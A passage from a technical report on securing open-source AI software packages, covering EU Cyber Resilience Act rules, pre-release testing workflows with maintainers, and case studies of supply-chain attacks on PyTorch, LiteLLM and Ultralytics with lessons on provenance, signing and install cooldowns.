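PyTorch and vLLM don't come with a trained language model, so an ordinary SBOM covers most of what they distribute. scikit-learn includes a few small datasets, such as a set of iris measurements from the 1930s, and could describe their origins fairly easily. The volunteers who fine-tuned a medical model in the earlier example could describe the conversations they collected, but they might know almost nothing about the company's original training data. They should mark those fields as unknown instead of guessing, because an integrator could mistake a guess for a checked fact.

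### Paperwork and automation

Critics of security checklists say that they reward projects for writing documents, and the Baseline is open to this objection at its higher levels. Only 4 of the 24 requirements at level 1 specify what a project's documentation must contain, compared with 10 of 19 at level 2 and 10 of 21 at level 3. Some of these documents, such as instructions for reporting a flaw, are plainly useful, but descriptions of each member's role, for example, will do less for security in a project whose two maintainers already know each other's roles.

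Automated checks can also reward projects for only appearing secure. *OpenSSF Scorecard*, a guide by the security company Apiiro, notes that a project can turn on branch protection without reviewing changes properly, or run tests that check almost nothing. Maintainers who care mainly about their project's score will find such shortcuts.

An automated scan takes maintainers very little time because it needs no questionnaire or meeting, but acting on the results is more work. XGBoost would have to pin 117 more build dependencies to get full marks on the pinning check. A tool could make most of the changes, but the maintainers would have to review them and then keep approving updates. They would also have to sort through the 75 listed vulnerabilities to find any that affect their users.

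Even well-funded projects probably fall short of the full Baseline. In a personal blog post, *What any project can learn from the Open Source Project Security Baseline*, trumant suspects that many of the companies that first supported OpenSSF don't follow every control in the projects they contribute to. An integrator would be unreasonable to demand level 3 from volunteers before using their package, but it could help them reach that level, for example by pinning the build dependencies itself or paying an engineer to be the second reviewer.

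## Testing with the community before a stable release

A project can review every change and score well on OpenSSF's checks while its file reader still crashes on a malicious model. Someone has to attack the software to find that kind of flaw. Outside testers usually wait for a stable version because its files no longer change. Testing an unfinished version is harder to organise, but repairs take much less work at that stage.

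### Why early testing helps and why it is hard

Suppose a contributor adds a faster model reader to PyTorch in July, and the new code contains a memory error. If a tester finds the error in a nightly build that month, the contributor can correct it with another pull request. Few people will have installed the faulty code, and most of them will soon replace it with a newer build.

If nobody finds the error until October, everyone who installed the latest stable release has it. The maintainers must write an advisory and prepare a patch release, which takes PyTorch four to five weeks. Companies that sell products containing PyTorch may also have to act under Article 13(21) of the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product doesn't meet the security requirements to immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. Fixing the error before the stable release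 keeps it from reaching those users and avoids the later work.

Early testing helps less when the flaw is old. A tester working on a nightly build may find an error that has been in the code for years and is therefore also in the stable version that most people use. Fixing the nightly build does not protect those users, and publishing the details would help attackers.

Unfinished code also changes constantly. vLLM's maintainers accept about forty commits a day, so two laboratories that test "the next version" a week apart are testing different software, and a tester who spends a week on one feature may report a flaw in code that someone has since rewritten.

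An outside tester usually has no contract with a community project, so the maintainers can release the package before the results arrive without breaking any agreement. They may also have promised their users a release date, which gives them a reason not to wait.

### What the law says about unfinished versions

Article 4(3) of the Cyber Resilience Act (EUR-Lex) prohibits member states from stopping companies from publishing test versions that don't yet comply with the Act. Each version must be available only for the limited period that testing requires, and must carry a visible sign stating that it doesn't comply and won't be available for any purpose other than testing. The exemption doesn't cover safety components under other EU laws, such as software that stops a machine when someone reaches into it.

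Recital 37 gives alpha versions, beta versions and release candidates as examples of unfinished software. Under the recital, the manufacturer should assess the risks before publishing a test version, follow the Act's rules on product security and vulnerability handling as far as possible, and not force users to upgrade to a test version. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own, so the two conditions in the article carry more weight.

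The European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 went further, stating that unfinished code shared during development, for example for testing or review, isn't placed on the market at all because its manufacturing phase isn't complete. The final guidance seems to keep this idea. According to the consultancy Star, it treats standalone software as placed on the market once development is finished and someone first offers it commercially in the EU.

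Most community projects don't need the exemption. For example, scikit-learn's maintainers don't supply their package commercially, so they can publish nightly builds without a sign saying the builds don't comply with the Act. BerriAI would need a sign if it gave customers a non-compliant beta of its paid LiteLLM edition. It would also have to stop offering the beta when testing ended, so a company can't avoid the Act by calling a finished product a beta for years.

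The Act doesn't set a maximum number of days for testing. A company that publishes a new test build every night could argue that each one is available only until the next replaces it, but the argument would be more convincing if the company also removed the old builds.

The exemption doesn't cover a finished product that an integrator builds with an unfinished package. If the firm with the office assistant sells a version that contains a PyTorch nightly build, the assistant must still comply. The firm would have to do due diligence on a component that changes every day, so it would probably be better off waiting for the stable release.

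### The attack on PyTorch's nightly builds

People use unfinished versions, as an attack on PyTorch in December 2022 showed. PyTorch's nightly builds for Linux depended on the package torchtriton, which the project distributed from its own download site. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. Python's installer, pip, gave PyPI precedence and installed the malicious package. Wiz (2022), a security company, classifies this as dependency confusion.

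According to PyTorch, anyone who used pip to install a Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. It contained a program that collected the machine's name, the username, environment variables (which often include passwords and access keys), SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more. It sent the data out in encrypted DNS queries, the requests computers use to look up internet addresses. The program ran only when code imported Triton, which PyTorch didn't do by default.

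The maintainers learned of the attack at about 4:40 p.m. GMT on Friday 30 December, and their public warning, PyTorch (2022), is dated 31 December. Stable releases were not affected. The maintainers removed the affected nightly builds, switched to a dependency called pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. They also asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and give them control of the old name.

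On 4 January, Nagoya University's *Security information about PyTorch* (2023) told the university's users to uninstall the affected packages, evidently because the university thought some of them might have installed a nightly build. PyTorch's notice doesn't give the number of victims. According to Wiz, the creator of the malicious package denied any bad intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Victims couldn't check this, so the safest response was to replace every password and key on the machine.

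A testing body that had only read PyTorch's source code would have missed this attack, because the malicious code was on PyPI. Testers therefore need to install a nightly build the way its users do and check where each file came from. They should also use an isolated machine with no passwords or private files.

### What outside reviews have found

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has reviewed open-source software since at least 2022 in a project called CAOS. The testers analyse the source code and also run the program. The table also includes a Swiss pilot by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity. The information comes from the BSI's contractor mgm; heise online's *BSI discovers serious vulnerabilities in Mastodon, some minor ones in Matrix* and *Password manager*; and the NCSC's *Pilot project for testing security vulnerabilities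 in open source software* (2025).

| Software | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two plug-ins for logging in with an electronic ID | 4 April to 25 May 2022 | No serious flaws |
| Mastodon 4.1.6, a social network, and Matrix, a messaging service | Autumn 2023 | Two high-risk flaws in Mastodon, minor ones in Matrix |
| Vaultwarden 1.30.3 and KeePass, two password managers | February to May 2024 | Two flaws rated "high" in Vaultwarden |
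| TYPO3, a website system, and QGIS, a mapping program | Results published October 2025 | Flaws in both, which their communities fixed |

These reviews show that a government agency can examine software it doesn't own and report flaws to the people who can fix them. In the Mastodon and Matrix review, the BSI immediately told the developers about critical flaws. But none of the programs is an AI package, and the BSI tested versions of Mastodon and Vaultwarden that people were already using. The review of the two small plug-ins took more than seven weeks, almost as long as PyTorch's release cycle.

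The Swiss NCSC was studying how to make such testing regular. In Germany, the BSI and ZenDiS, a government-owned company for digital sovereignty, planned a platform with common testing standards and a secure system for building software. They hoped to have it ready in 2026, according to heise online's *BSI and ZenDiS*.

Non-profit groups have done more work on AI packages. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) arranges audits and helps projects work with the auditors. In January and February 2026, Trail of Bits audited ExecuTorch, PyTorch's software for running models on phones and other small devices, with support from the Alpha-Omega fund. The auditors focused on how ExecuTorch reads model files, whether its C++ code handles memory safely, and whether it checks the data it loads. This was a good scope because it covers two of the main weaknesses of machine-learning packages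 and leaves out almost everything else.

In late 2024, OSTIF and Alpha-Omega also tried a broader approach, working with the security company Ada Logics to audit 25 widely used AI projects. Korczynski and Korczynski, of Ada Logics, explain that the team chose projects by their popularity, GitHub activity and relevance to language models. An audit of 25 projects can show which need help most urgently, but it can't examine each as closely as the ExecuTorch audit did.

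Trail of Bits' 2023 audit of safetensors is the closest of these precedents to early testing. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned it before Hugging Face made safetensors its default format. The auditors found no flaw that would let a model file run code, but they did find weak header checks, which the developers corrected before many more people came to depend on the format.

### Continuous fuzzing

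Unlike an audit, which ends after a few weeks, fuzzing can continue for as long as someone provides the computers. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has continuously fuzzed open-source projects since 2016. Someone first writes a short program, called a fuzz target, that passes random or malformed data to one part of the package, such as its model reader. OSS-Fuzz regularly rebuilds the package from its latest code and runs the target on it. It reports crashes privately to the maintainers and normally publishes them after 90 days, or sooner if there is a fix.

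This suits unfinished software well because the service tests new code long before a stable release. However, it tests only the parts of a package for which someone has written a fuzz target. OpenSSF's Scorecard found no fuzzing in XGBoost or TorchRec.

llama.cpp shows how much there may still be to find in a popular package. In August, Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reported that researchers had identified ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, including cases where the program used memory that it had already given up.

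### National AI institutes

Government AI institutes mostly test models and the applications built on them. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, an open-source package for evaluating models, and its American counterpart tested DeepSeek's open-weight models in 2025. Also in 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired specialist testers with companies using generative AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, tests models and assesses how companies manage open-source software.

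These programmes could detect that a model gives dangerous answers, but are less likely to find a memory error in the package that runs it. A national cybersecurity agency such as the BSI has more relevant experience, while an AI institute could advise on how people use the packages.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2022 workshop of security and AI experts recommended that governments move beyond writing standards and provide test beds or enable audits. The experts were discussing the security of AI models, but their recommendation makes at least as much sense for packages, because maintainers can usually fix a package without the expense of retraining a model.

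### Reports that come with patches

Several recent efforts have offered maintainers fixes as well as bug reports. In June 2026, engineers from Trail of Bits spent a week using AI to look for flaws in important open-source projects as part of Patch the Planet, an initiative with OpenAI. They found hundreds of bugs and sent 64 pull requests and 51 issue reports to 19 projects. Maintainers had accepted 37 of the pull requests (58%) by the time PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, summarised the results.

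The engineers found some of the bugs by studying old CVEs and looking for the same mistake elsewhere. This approach would also work for the unsafe code that was copied from one inference server to another. PentesterLab points out that after receiving a bug report, the maintainer still has to reproduce the problem, judge its severity, write a fix and test it. A good patch saves the maintainer much of this work and can include a test that stops the bug from coming back.

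An earlier project better shows how slowly maintainers may respond. Between August and November 2023, OpenRefactory checked 1,079 projects with support from Alpha-Omega and submitted 168 bug reports, 79 of them about security or reliability. Staff reviewed the results by hand before sending them, and often included a fix. Hafiz and Ahamed, who work for OpenRefactory, write that maintainers accepted about 45% of the reports and challenged about 5%. The other half were still waiting for a decision. A testing body that wants its findings fixed before a release therefore has to arrange in advance for someone to be available to read them.

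### An eight-step workflow

The precedents suggest a way for a testing body and a community project to work together before a release.

1. The testing body and at least two maintainers agree on a threat model and scope. They write down which attackers and features the tests will cover, when the tests will take place and which kinds of flaw could hold up the release. Otherwise they may end up in an argument like the one over Ray's missing password.
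2. The testing body writes new tests and offers them to the project as pull requests. The maintainers decide which to add to CI. Short tests can run on every proposed change, while fuzzing that takes hours can run overnight.
3. The testing body installs and tests nightly builds, and records the exact commit behind each one. If a test fails, it looks for the first faulty build by testing one from the middle of the period and repeatedly halving the range. It can search eight weeks of nightly builds in this way with no more than six tests.
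4. The release engineers create the release branch and publish a release candidate. The testing body switches to the candidate.
5. The testing body reports each flaw privately, with instructions or a file that reproduces it and, where possible, a patch.
6. The maintainers rank the findings, because they know the code and how people use it. The testing body can publish its own rating later if it disagrees.
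7. A tester who didn't write the patch checks the corrected version. The tester runs the original attack again, tries variations on it and makes sure that normal functions still work.
8. The testing body publishes a summary once users can install the fixes. It names the version, lists what the tests covered and left out, and describes any disagreement about the findings.

Even the initial contact can take effort. In *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, a post on the project's public forum, Derek_OSTIF offered an audit. The replies pointed to vLLM's security policy and its vulnerability management team, and suggested opening an issue on GitHub or emailing the team's members. Projects could make this easier by naming someone to handle offers of testing, since a channel for reporting individual flaws isn't designed for planning an audit.

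Private reporting can also fail because the project hasn't turned it on. In that case, OpenRefactory posts a public message saying that it may have found a vulnerability and asking the maintainers to enable private reporting. The message omits the details, so it gives attackers little help.

Step 7 is especially important for AI-written patches. A team working on an OpenSSF-supported project reviewed 630 such patches by hand and found that 20% to 40% were wrong, even though they had passed every automated check. According to OpenSSF, pooling patches from several AI systems and choosing the most promising one reduced these errors. Someone who understands the package still has to read the chosen patch.

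### What may block a release

The maintainers should decide whether to delay a release, because they will have to support the result. An outside body with a veto could hold up a package indefinitely without being responsible for its users. But the maintainers can commit themselves in advance to treating certain flaws as blockers. For PyTorch, a reasonable list might be:

- a model file that runs code despite the default safeguards
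- a model file that makes the program write outside its own memory
- a new feature that accepts network connections from strangers by default
- an earlier security fix that no longer works

Such a list would fill a gap, since PyTorch's criteria for patch releases don't list security flaws separately. The maintainers could add a less serious flaw to the public issue list and fix it in the next version.

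A company has less freedom than a volunteer project. From December 2027, BerriAI may not put its paid edition on the EU market with a known exploitable vulnerability. If a tester privately reports such a flaw in a release candidate, the company has to deal with it before selling the stable version.

### A worked example with PyTorch 2.14

The left and middle columns below follow PyTorch's real timetable for version 2.14. The testing is hypothetical.

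| Dates in 2026 | PyTorch's timetable | What the testing body would do |
|---|---|---|
| 6–17 July | Development on the main branch | Agree on the threat model and scope |
| 20 July–7 August | Deadline for new features on 7 August | Offer tests for CI and test nightly builds |
| 10–21 August | First release candidate in the week of 10 August | Test the candidate and report flaws |
| 24 August–1 September | Final release candidate in the week of 24 August | Check the fixes |
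| 2 September | Stable release | Compare the published files with those it tested |
| From mid-September | Work on the next version | Publish the summary |

Suppose the testers find a memory error on 29 July in code that a contributor added the week before. The maintainers accept a fix two days later, and it goes out in the next nightly build, so the flaw never reaches a stable release.

On 13 August the testers find another memory error, this time one that is also in version 2.13. PyTorch's fixes go into the public main branch first, so an attacker could study the fix and exploit the error against people who still run 2.13. A patch release for 2.13 would come out on 10 September at the earliest, after the planned stable release of 2.14 on 2 September. The maintainers might therefore prepare the fix privately, add it to both branches just before the final candidate, and publish the advisory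 with the stable release. Attackers would have about a week to notice the fix before most users could install it. That is still a risk, but a smaller one than publishing the fix on 14 August.

A serious flaw found on 28 August would be the hardest to handle, because any change to the final candidate means building a new one and repeating long tests. If the flaw is in a new feature, the release managers could remove the feature and bring it back eight weeks later. If it is in old code that users need, the managers would have to choose between releasing late and releasing with a known flaw.

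The next table gives illustrative estimates of how much time this would take PyTorch's maintainers if the testing body sent ten reports, six of which described real flaws, and provided a patch for each of the six.

| Task for maintainers | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the threat model and scope | 2 people × 3 hours | 6 |
| Review new tests for CI | 4 pull requests × 2 hours | 8 |
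| Read and rank the reports | 10 reports × 1 hour | 10 |
| Review patches | 6 patches × 2.5 hours | 15 |
| Move late fixes to the release branch | 2 fixes × 2 hours | 4 |
| Read the test results and summary | 1 person × 3 hours | 3 |
| Total | | 46 |

If two testers each worked for six 35-hour weeks, they would spend 420 hours, about nine times the maintainers' 46. That division seems fair, since the testing body chose to do the work and can pay its staff. It could also pay the maintainers, which would cost €4,600 at €100 an hour.

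The estimate depends heavily on how well the testers prepare their reports. If they provided no patches and the maintainers needed eight hours to write and test each fix, the total would rise from 46 to 79 hours. If they provided patches but sent 60 unchecked scanner results instead of ten reports, the total would be 96 hours.

PyTorch has enough paid engineers to spend 46 hours on testing over two months. A volunteer who can spare four hours a week would need almost twelve weeks and could do no other work on the package in that time. For a package maintained by such a volunteer, the testing body should narrow the scope to one feature, such as the file reader, or pay for the volunteer's time.

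vLLM would need a different schedule because it releases a version every two weeks. Even if each later round reused the original scope and tests and took only 32 hours, 26 rounds a year would cost the maintainers 832 hours, or roughly half of a full-time job. It would make more sense to examine one version closely every few months and rely on CI and fuzzing for the versions in between.

### Objections to testing by outside bodies

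In the workflow above, outside testing delays a release only if it finds a flaw that the maintainers have already agreed to treat as a blocker. Frequent releases make it easier to leave out an unsafe feature, because it can be fixed and included in the next version a few weeks later. This would be much harder for a project that releases once a year.

False alarms are a more serious problem. Maintainers already receive large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, and a government agency that ran a scanner and forwarded the results would add to them. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) collects advice from maintainers and security engineers on reducing this burden, but also describes AI as a promising way to give developers security expertise they lack. A testing body could agree to send only findings it has reproduced, and to stop sending new ones when the maintainers have,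 say, five waiting. The limit shouldn't apply to flaws attackers are already exploiting.

Testers who help write a package may lose their independence in judging it, since a tester who has spent a month on a patch may not want to find fault with it. Having another tester check the patch helps, as does publishing disagreements about severity. However, a laboratory that needs complete independence for a formal certificate might have to stop writing patches, which would leave maintainers with more work.

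Independence matters for the project too. If one government pays for most of a package's security work, maintainers may feel pressure to prioritize the features that government uses. They can limit this pressure by keeping control of the code and accepting help from several sources. Maintainers of a project with contributors in many countries may also not want one country's security agency to see every flaw first.

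That concern is strongest where an agency might keep a flaw secret to use it for spying or police work. The United States published its rules for such decisions in 2017, and Britain published its own in 2018. Both governments say they normally favour disclosure, but they can still keep a flaw secret. In China, the dispute over Log4j showed that the authorities may expect a company to tell them promptly about a flaw in someone else's package.

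A written promise to report every finding would help, although outsiders couldn't easily check that the agency had kept it. It is safer to give the work to a body with no intelligence role, such as an independent audit group. The project can also ask for the fuzz targets and other tests so that its maintainers can run them and check for crashes the agency didn't report.

Private companies can also withhold information about flaws. OpenUK, a British open-technology organisation, describes commercial services that give security fixes to paying members first and promise to pass them on to the public project. It suggests measuring how long each fix takes to reach the public project and what share of findings leads to a public fix. No vendor publishes either figure. Testing bodies could start by publishing both for their own work.

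The last objection is that any certificate for PyTorch 2.14 would be out of date when version 2.15 appeared. This is true of a certificate for the whole package, which is a good reason to publish a dated test report instead. The report stays accurate because it covers only one version, and the new tests in CI continue to check later ones.

A company that has assessed a product containing PyTorch doesn't necessarily have to repeat the assessment after every update. *The new CRA guidance in practice*, by the security testing firm SCHUTZWERK, says the company needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification, and that neither the version number nor the amount of new code determines whether a change is substantial. A security fix usually isn't, but a new feature that gives attackers another way in might be. Even then, the company can limit the new assessment to the modified part, according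 to Addleshaw Goddard. If PyTorch 2.15 changed only the file reader, for example, the company could retest the reader and keep its earlier results for the rest.

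## Publishing a release that users can verify

In the PyTorch example, the testing body checked on release day that the published files matched the ones it had tested. Few users could make this check. Users run one command to install a file that an automated process built and uploaded. An attacker who gets into that process can add malicious code that never appears in the project's source. In 2026 attackers did this twice to LiteLLM, the gateway that passes requests to language models.

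### From the repository to the user

A release starts from a commit in the project's repository. A workflow, which is a script that the code-hosting site runs automatically, copies the code to a temporary machine, builds the package and uploads it to PyPI. Most users install a wheel, an archive that is ready to run. Some projects also publish container images, which bundle the package with everything it needs.

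Several safeguards protect this route, and each proves something different.

| Safeguard | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person review | Two accounts approved the change or the release | Whether two people controlled those accounts |
| Trusted publishing | The upload came from a workflow that the project registered with PyPI | Whether the workflow built the right code |
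| Provenance attestation | Which workflow produced this exact file | Whether anyone had tampered with the workflow or its tools |
| Signature | The holder of a key, or a named identity, signed this exact file | Whether the signer knew what the file contained |

Trusted publishing lets a workflow upload to PyPI without a stored token, which is a kind of password. The maintainers tell PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity, which PyPI exchanges for an upload token that expires within minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends this method because a thief can use a long-lived token long after an unnoticed theft.

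A provenance attestation is a signed record that links a file's hash to the workflow that produced it. PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024. At that time pip didn't check them, so users could notice a missing attestation if they looked for it, but pip would still install the file.

### The SLSA levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF framework, has three build levels based on how hard it is to fake a provenance record.

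| Build level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project provides provenance for its files | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit; an attacker could still forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the provenance | Changes to the file or the record after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys out of reach of the build steps | One build tampering with another, or a malicious build step forging the record |

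The build levels don't assess whether the source code is safe. If an attacker commits malicious code from a stolen maintainer account, a level 3 build will still accurately record where that code came from. SLSA has since added separate levels for source code, the highest of which requires two trusted people to agree on each change.

Users also have to know what the record should contain. A valid attestation from an unexpected repository should worry them, but they will notice it only if they know which repository to expect.

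### March 2026: a compromised security scanner

The first attack on LiteLLM began on 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its hash, so it installed the malicious one.

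LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer describe two further causes in a written version of a public meeting (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner could therefore read a PyPI token it did not need.

The attackers used the token to bypass LiteLLM's pipeline and upload files straight to PyPI. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Both versions stole passwords and access keys. The source code on GitHub was unaffected. The official container image was also unaffected because it installed pinned versions of its dependencies, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

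People noticed the attack because a bug in the malware kept starting new processes until the machine crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. A more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for longer. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the attackers also used a compromised GitHub account to close the public report of the attack and to publish 70 of the company's private repositories. A project therefore needs a way to warn users that doesn't depend on its GitHub accounts.

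LiteLLM says the files were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes passed between their upload and their quarantine, which blocks further installation. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time, and this count supports its figure. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, counting all versions. Over 152 minutes, 119,000 downloads average about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate. Over 40 minutes, they would average almost 3,000 a minute, far above the normal rate.

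The number of victims is much less certain. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK estimated the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 CI pipelines. CloudSEK described these figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification. The pipeline figure is more than three times the number of downloads. Companies that keep their own copies of PyPI packages could account for some of the difference, since one download can then supply many pipelines. Even so, the figure is probably closer to how many pipelines could have installed the malware than to how many did.

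The attackers got in through the Trivy scanner, the only security measure LiteLLM was running in March. Pinning Trivy to a known version or running it in a separate environment without the publishing token would have stopped the attack at the start, but LiteLLM did neither. It also didn't use trusted publishing, which would have left no long-lived PyPI token to steal, although a scanner in the same job as the upload could still have requested a temporary one.

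The malicious files had no valid provenance, because the attackers uploaded them from outside the pipeline. But LiteLLM had been publishing with a stored token, so its users had no reason to expect an attestation. Another warning sign was that the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub (Willison, 2026).

### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM's maintainers rebuilt the release process within a week. According to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, the changes included isolated environments for tests and scans, a separate repository for releases, trusted publishing and signed container images. The maintainers planned to add SLSA provenance but had not yet done so. These changes dealt well with the causes of the March attack. In October, however, an attacker gained control of an account that could switch the protections off.

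Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to 27 May, when a configuration file was committed to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform for running AI agents. The company soon noticed, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys as ones to revoke, but nobody revoked the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the commit.

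The agent platform needed only limited GitHub rights for its job of opening pull requests, but it held a token from the GitHub organisation owner's account, with full access to every repository. GitHub treats this kind of token as having already passed two-factor login, so the attacker didn't need a second factor even for sensitive changes. The attacker then ran workflows that copied out stored secrets, and obtained tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights.

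Next, the attacker tried to make the release repository build code from a malicious repository. The approval rules blocked this change, so the attacker used the owner's token to disable them and then made the change.

Publishing a release normally required an authorised engineer to start it and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to get fixes out faster, so that any two engineers could publish a release, one starting it and the other approving it. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention in the audit logs.

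Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October, which was 4:39 in the morning in California. The company noticed shortly before 13:00. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum, gives the times for each site:

| Where users got the file | Available from (UTC) | Available until (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 | 13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
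| GitHub's container registry | 11:46 | 13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:46 | 14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |

The container images took longer to remove because the company first had to wake the people with access to the registry.

The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. Martin (2026) reports the same figure in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* and writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users. That estimate of users may be too high because, as Park notes, automated mirrors and CI caches also download packages. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, but some credentials had certainly been stolen, since Wiz saw the attacker testing Amazon cloud logins about four and a half hours after the upload.

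The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program unrelated to LiteLLM. Because pip is a Python program, users had to delete the malicious files before using pip to install a safe version. They then had to replace every password and key that the machine could reach.

### Why the October safeguards failed

Revoking the master key in May would have prevented the attack. Giving the agent platform a token that could only open pull requests would have limited the damage, because the attacker could not have used that token to disable the approval rules. Both measures would have taken effect long before the release process began.

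Trusted publishing worked as designed but did not stop the attack. PyPI checks that an upload comes from the registered workflow, and the attacker's upload did. Two-person approval also failed, because GitHub counted approvals from two accounts that the same attacker controlled.

In a post that LiteLLM lists among its incident reports, the company's chief executive, chief technology officer and director of security later wrote that its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version. The container images therefore had genuine signatures. A provenance attestation for the PyPI files would also have been valid and would have named LiteLLM's usual release repository. It would not normally have named the malicious repository, because a basic attestation identifies the workflow that ran but not everything that workflow downloaded.

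Comparing the LiteLLM 1.107.0 package with its public source code would have revealed the attack. Singh (2026) compared them file by file in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* and found an added line in the build settings that appeared in no public commit. After the March attack, the blog post *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* had recommended watching for such mismatches. Checking only for a matching version on GitHub might have given false reassurance, since GitHub had a tag for 1.107.0.

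A full comparison is hard to automate, though. Singh found that four other files also differed from the repository, as they do in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. The tag for 1.107.0 pointed to a commit labelled 1.108.0. Reproducible builds would make the check much easier, because anyone who builds the same commit gets an identical file, so any difference is suspicious.

After the attack, the company removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began revoking all its tokens. Since 15 November it has signed its container images using a short-lived certificate for the workflow instead of a stored key. This leaves no signing key to steal, but a hijacked workflow could still produce a valid signature.

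### The Ultralytics attack of December 2024

An earlier attack had shown that a malicious file can have valid provenance. In December 2024, attackers targeted Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package that, like LiteLLM, belongs to a company. They opened a pull request from a branch whose name contained commands, and a badly written workflow ran them. This let the attackers plant files in a cache that the release workflow also used.

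The release workflow then built version 8.3.41 from genuine source code and the poisoned cache. The resulting package contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines, and the workflow uploaded it to PyPI through trusted publishing with valid attestations. The package stayed online for roughly twelve hours. The maintainers published version 8.3.42 as a replacement before they had found the cause, so it contained the same program.

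Two days later the attackers uploaded two more versions directly using an old PyPI token that the project had not deleted when it adopted trusted publishing. These versions had no attestations, which suggested to investigators that they had not come from the project's workflow.

| | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 | Ultralytics, first two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got in | A malicious scanner read a stored token | An exposed key led to the owner's token | A workflow ran commands hidden in a branch name |
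| Where the file was built | Outside the project's pipeline | In the genuine pipeline, from the attacker's code | In the genuine pipeline, with a poisoned cache |
| Valid provenance | None | Genuine signatures on the container images | Valid attestations |
| What would have stopped it | A pinned scanner, or a token out of its reach | Revoking the key | A workflow that didn't run text from strangers |
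| What was present and failed | The scanner itself | Trusted publishing, approval by two accounts, signing | Trusted publishing and attestations |

A build that met SLSA level 3 would have blocked the first Ultralytics attack, because that level forbids one build from altering a cache that another build uses. It would not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM, because the attacker had the rights to change what the pipeline built.

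Provenance also helps maintainers work out where to look after an attack. If a malicious file has no attestation and the project normally publishes one, someone has probably stolen an upload token. If the attestation is valid, the maintainers need to examine their workflows, build tools and accounts. In that case, replacing the PyPI password would not help, and releasing a quick replacement could repeat the Ultralytics mistake.

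### Waiting before installing

Users can protect themselves from many of these attacks by waiting before they install a new version. PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore recently uploaded files, such as those from the last three days. The malicious LiteLLM versions were all gone within three hours, so this setting would have protected anyone who installed the package from PyPI.

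A cooldown also delays security fixes, which could be dangerous when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. PyPI therefore advises users to also scan for vulnerabilities and install urgent fixes early. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the cooldown for security updates by default.

If everyone waited three days before installing a new release, no user would encounter malware during that time, and it might go unreported. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about the March attack. But security companies also examine new uploads without relying on them in their own products, and one of them, Upwind, was the first to report the October attack. Cooldowns should keep working as long as enough people examine new uploads this way.

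PyPI also recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of each dependency. A user who installs from a lock file gets the same files each time and avoids a malicious new version until someone updates the lock file. An integrator can use both methods without help from the maintainers.

### Signatures on model files

Users often download models from Hugging Face or a company's own storage, where PyPI's attestations don't apply. OpenSSF released the first stable version of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool calculates a hash for every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. One signature can therefore cover weights split across dozens of files, and verification fails if any file has changed.

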